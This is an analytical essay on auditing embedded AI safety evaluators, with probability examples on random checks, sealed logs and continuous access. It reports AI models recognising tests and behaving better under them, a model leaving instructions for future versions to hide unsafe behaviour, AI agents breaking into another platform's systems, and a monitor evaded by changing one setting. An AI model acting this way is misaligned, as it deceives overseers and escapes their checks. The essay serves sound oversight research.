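The inspection game assumes that an evaluator who fails an audit loses something. In safety testing, the obvious penalty is to stop using the tester, but there are very few to choose from. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, mention that few organisations can do embedded work. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion would worsen the shortage by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

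Suppose four organisations can each test three models at once, and developers need twelve tests. Dismissing one organisation would leave three models untested, so a principal would seldom do it. As with the pollution inspections in Gujarat, a penalty that rarely follows a failed check deters little. A smaller penalty that the principal would impose, such as making the tester repeat the work at its own expense, is a better deterrent.

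The small number of reports is also a problem. A tester who writes six reports a year under an audit rate of 20% has a 26% chance of not being audited that year. The result of a single audit is also weak evidence of whether a tester is careful. If one tester in 20 is careless, and 60% of careless work and 20% of careful work fails an audit, about six in seven failed audits will be of careful testers' work. A buyer of labels can avoid this by judging a labeller on a hundred items, but no tester will have written a hundred comparable reports.

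A client that prefers good news can make it more likely by narrowing the scope of the test, even if the tester is honest. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that METR's first assessment there is less expansive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. If a danger is equally likely to lie in any of ten areas and the tester may examine only three, flawless work will find it at most 30% of the time, and an audit of that work would find nothing wrong. Assigning and paying testers centrally would remove some of the client's influence, but OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for the pilot and still decides what Transluce sees. A principal could weaken this control by having the developer prepare all ten areas for inspection and then choosing three by public lottery.

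The principal also cannot wait for visible harm to reveal which testers are careless. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, a careful tester misses 40% of those and a careless one misses 80%, and one in ten missed dangers causes visible harm within a year. Harm would then follow 0.2% of a careful tester's reports and 0.4% of a careless tester's. Telling the two kinds of tester apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either kind for the other, would take about 8,000 reports from each tester.

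It is also unclear who the principal is. No federal agency supervises compliance with the accord. Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance independently. Under that law, the developer is again the client, and the auditor is another evaluator whom nobody checks.

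The board committees come closest to filling the role for now. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's unredacted findings, so it could have someone re-examine them without making confidential material public. But a committee of the developer's own board is a weak substitute for a regulator, because many of the people a dangerous model might harm have no say in who sits on it.

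### How hard safety research is to judge

Even a willing principal would need auditors who can recognise good safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something close to this ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported their confidence. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong views, and asked AI models to pick the better one in each.

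They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26, so even this result is only moderate evidence that the model was doing more than guessing.

Suppose an auditor agreed with a careful tester's choices 77% of the time and with a guessing tester's choices half the time. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates would then be 0.27. In the running example, with $20 of effort and a $100 stake, the principal would have to audit 74% of the work. If an AI auditor agreed with careful testers 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.10, and auditing all the work would not be enough.

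TASTE measures whether experts agree about which ideas look promising before anyone has done the research. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it does not measure whether the experts were right. It also does not test whether an auditor can notice a skipped run or a misread transcript, which should be much easier. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to how well auditors can check a tester's records, but it does suggest that they may disagree about whether the tester looked for the right dangers. It may overstate agreement on that question, because Baig and colleagues had already discarded the pairs on which researchers were unsure.

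Using AI to read large volumes of records has also gone badly in at least one real investigation. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports.

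### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a chimney in Gujarat, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being measured. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report from 2025, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it. Anthropic saw signs that the model had noticed something artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios. Models that notice a test tend to follow the rules more strictly, so the results can make them look safer than they are. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a more troubling case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

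Kovařík and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a test remains informative about how a model will act in use only if its designers allow for the possibility that the model understands its situation and reasons strategically. They propose using game theory to examine the reasoning behind claims that a test has shown a model to be safe.

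Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. It will misbehave in 0.2% of tests. A careful tester who runs 500 tests should expect to see one case of misbehaviour, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. An auditor who reran 100 of the tests would also see none 82% of the time. If neither saw any, the audit would confirm that the tester had worked carefully, even though the report was wrong. The same problem arises when auditors share careless labellers' preference for long answers, except that here the model causes the shared error.

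Making tests indistinguishable from real work would help, but it wouldn't show how a model behaves when it is sure it isn't being tested. Suppose a model gains one unit by misbehaving in real use and loses 99 units if a test catches it, because the developer retrains it. If it can't tell tests from real use, it does best to behave well whenever at least 1% of its tasks are tests. This is the inspection game again, with the model in the evaluator's place. The tester then sees a model that behaves well because it might be under test.

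A tester inside the company can avoid some of this by examining records of real work. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Suppose Apollo's staff read the records of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no attempts. If they would notice half of any attempts in those records, they can be 95% confident that the models make an attempt in fewer than 0.2% of tasks. Across a million tasks, there could still be up to 2,000 attempts. Random sampling can therefore support a claim that such behaviour is rare, but it can't show that it has never happened.

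### What an auditor could check at random

A principal can make up for the shortage of reports by checking random parts of each one. The tester would hand over a sealed copy of its code, logs, transcripts and scores along with the report, and a public lottery would then pick what to check. Sealing the files before the draw prevents the kind of late repairs that KPMG's staff made after seeing a leaked inspection list. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model version tested, since a later one may behave differently.

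In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a model 200 tasks and runs each ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Each run costs $30 in computing and set-up, and carefully reading its transcript costs $25 in effort, whoever does it. Careful testing therefore costs $110,000.

| Check | Amount | Cost | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare logs with the report | All 2,000 runs, at $1 each | $2,000 | Invented, missing or miscounted runs |
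| Score transcripts again | 100 random runs | $2,500 | Careless reading |
| Run tests again | 20 random tasks, ten runs each | $11,000 | Faulty set-ups |

The total is $15,500, or 14% of the cost of the original work. For about the same money, the principal could fully repeat one report in seven, but the other six would go unchecked.

Software can compare the logs with the report, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them. The auditor can also compare the tester's logs with the developer's own record of requests to the model, which makes invented runs harder to hide.

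Re-scoring gives the tester a reason to read the transcripts. Suppose the auditor disagrees with 10% of scores from a careful reading and 30% of scores from someone who didn't read. A tester who reads nothing saves $50,000 of effort and should expect 20 more disagreements in the sample of 100. Deducting slightly more than $2,500 from the fee for each disagreement outweighs that saving. It also deters a tester from skipping only part of the reading, because the saving and the expected deduction shrink together. A careful tester would lose about $25,000 on average, which the principal could add to the fee in advance and expect to recover through the deductions.

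This contract assumes there is a fee to deduct from. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce is doing its OpenAI pilot without payment. The principal could instead publish such testers' rates of disagreement for donors and future clients to see. Each published rate would need a margin of error, since a careful tester with an expected rate of 10% could easily get anything from 5% to 16% in a sample of 100.

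The results of rerun tests are harder to interpret because a model doesn't always behave the same way. If it misbehaves in 5% of runs of a given task, ten runs will show no misbehaviour 60% of the time. If an honest tester and an auditor each do ten runs, the tester will see no misbehaviour and the auditor will see some about one time in four. The auditor should therefore compare totals over many runs. If the tester saw no misbehaviour in 200 runs and the auditor sees it ten times in another 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

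If 20 of the 200 tasks had a faulty set-up, the draw of 20 tasks would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only one task were faulty, the chance would be 10%. The principal can improve the odds of checking the 20 tasks that matter most to the report's conclusion by taking half its sample from them. Each of those tasks then has a 50% chance of a rerun, while each of the other 180 still has a chance of about 6%.

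The tester should also deposit its scoring rule before it starts. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously with the scoring rule. Without a rule fixed in advance, an auditor who got a different result couldn't tell whether the cause was careless work or a different scoring rule.

None of these checks reveals a test that the tester never thought to run. Models with planted flaws can show whether a tester can find unexpected dangers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers some help by designing assessments around developers' specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. An auditor can then ask what evidence the tester gathered on each claim, though this would still miss dangers that no claim covers.

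### The case for continuous access

Charnock and colleagues would rather have evaluators work continuously inside the company than run occasional tests from outside. Developers keep changing their models, tools and safeguards, so a report can soon be out of date. Evaluators on site can also ask follow-up questions and compare what the company tells them with what they see. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, and would let the developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

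Their best evidence is a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting would cause the agents' activity to be misclassified, making the monitor much less likely to examine it. METR described the flaw as highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Rerunning a sample of ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed it. The pilot shows that outside tests miss some flaws of this kind, but a single pilot can't establish how often embedded evaluators find them.

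If a safeguard stops working for two weeks at some point in the year, a single two-week review has about an 8% chance of overlapping with the lapse, and four such reviews have about a 31% chance. An evaluator on site who checks the safeguard at a random moment every week will make at least one check during the lapse. The developer also can't prepare for a check if it doesn't know when it will happen. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option but recommend continuous ones.

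Continuous access doesn't solve the problem of careless evaluators. Six people can't read everything that a large AI company produces, and outsiders can't see which parts they skipped. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell's firm has an interest in more security work, but banking supports the point. Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who are rotated. Rotation matters because evaluators who stay for years may grow lenient.

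Random checks could therefore be part of continuous access as well as an alternative to it. The resident evaluators would choose at random which logs, safeguards and past incidents to examine, and a second team would re-examine a random part of their work. At OpenAI, the second team could come from one of the other embedded groups. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months there, so re-examining 5% of their work should take one person about five weeks. But the few organisations in this field may be reluctant to criticise one another, particularly if each expects the other to check its work next.

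The second team would need the same access as the first, and OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises. OpenAI would have to approve the second team before the lottery. Otherwise, it could cancel any audit it disliked by turning the auditors away once it saw which work they were going to check.
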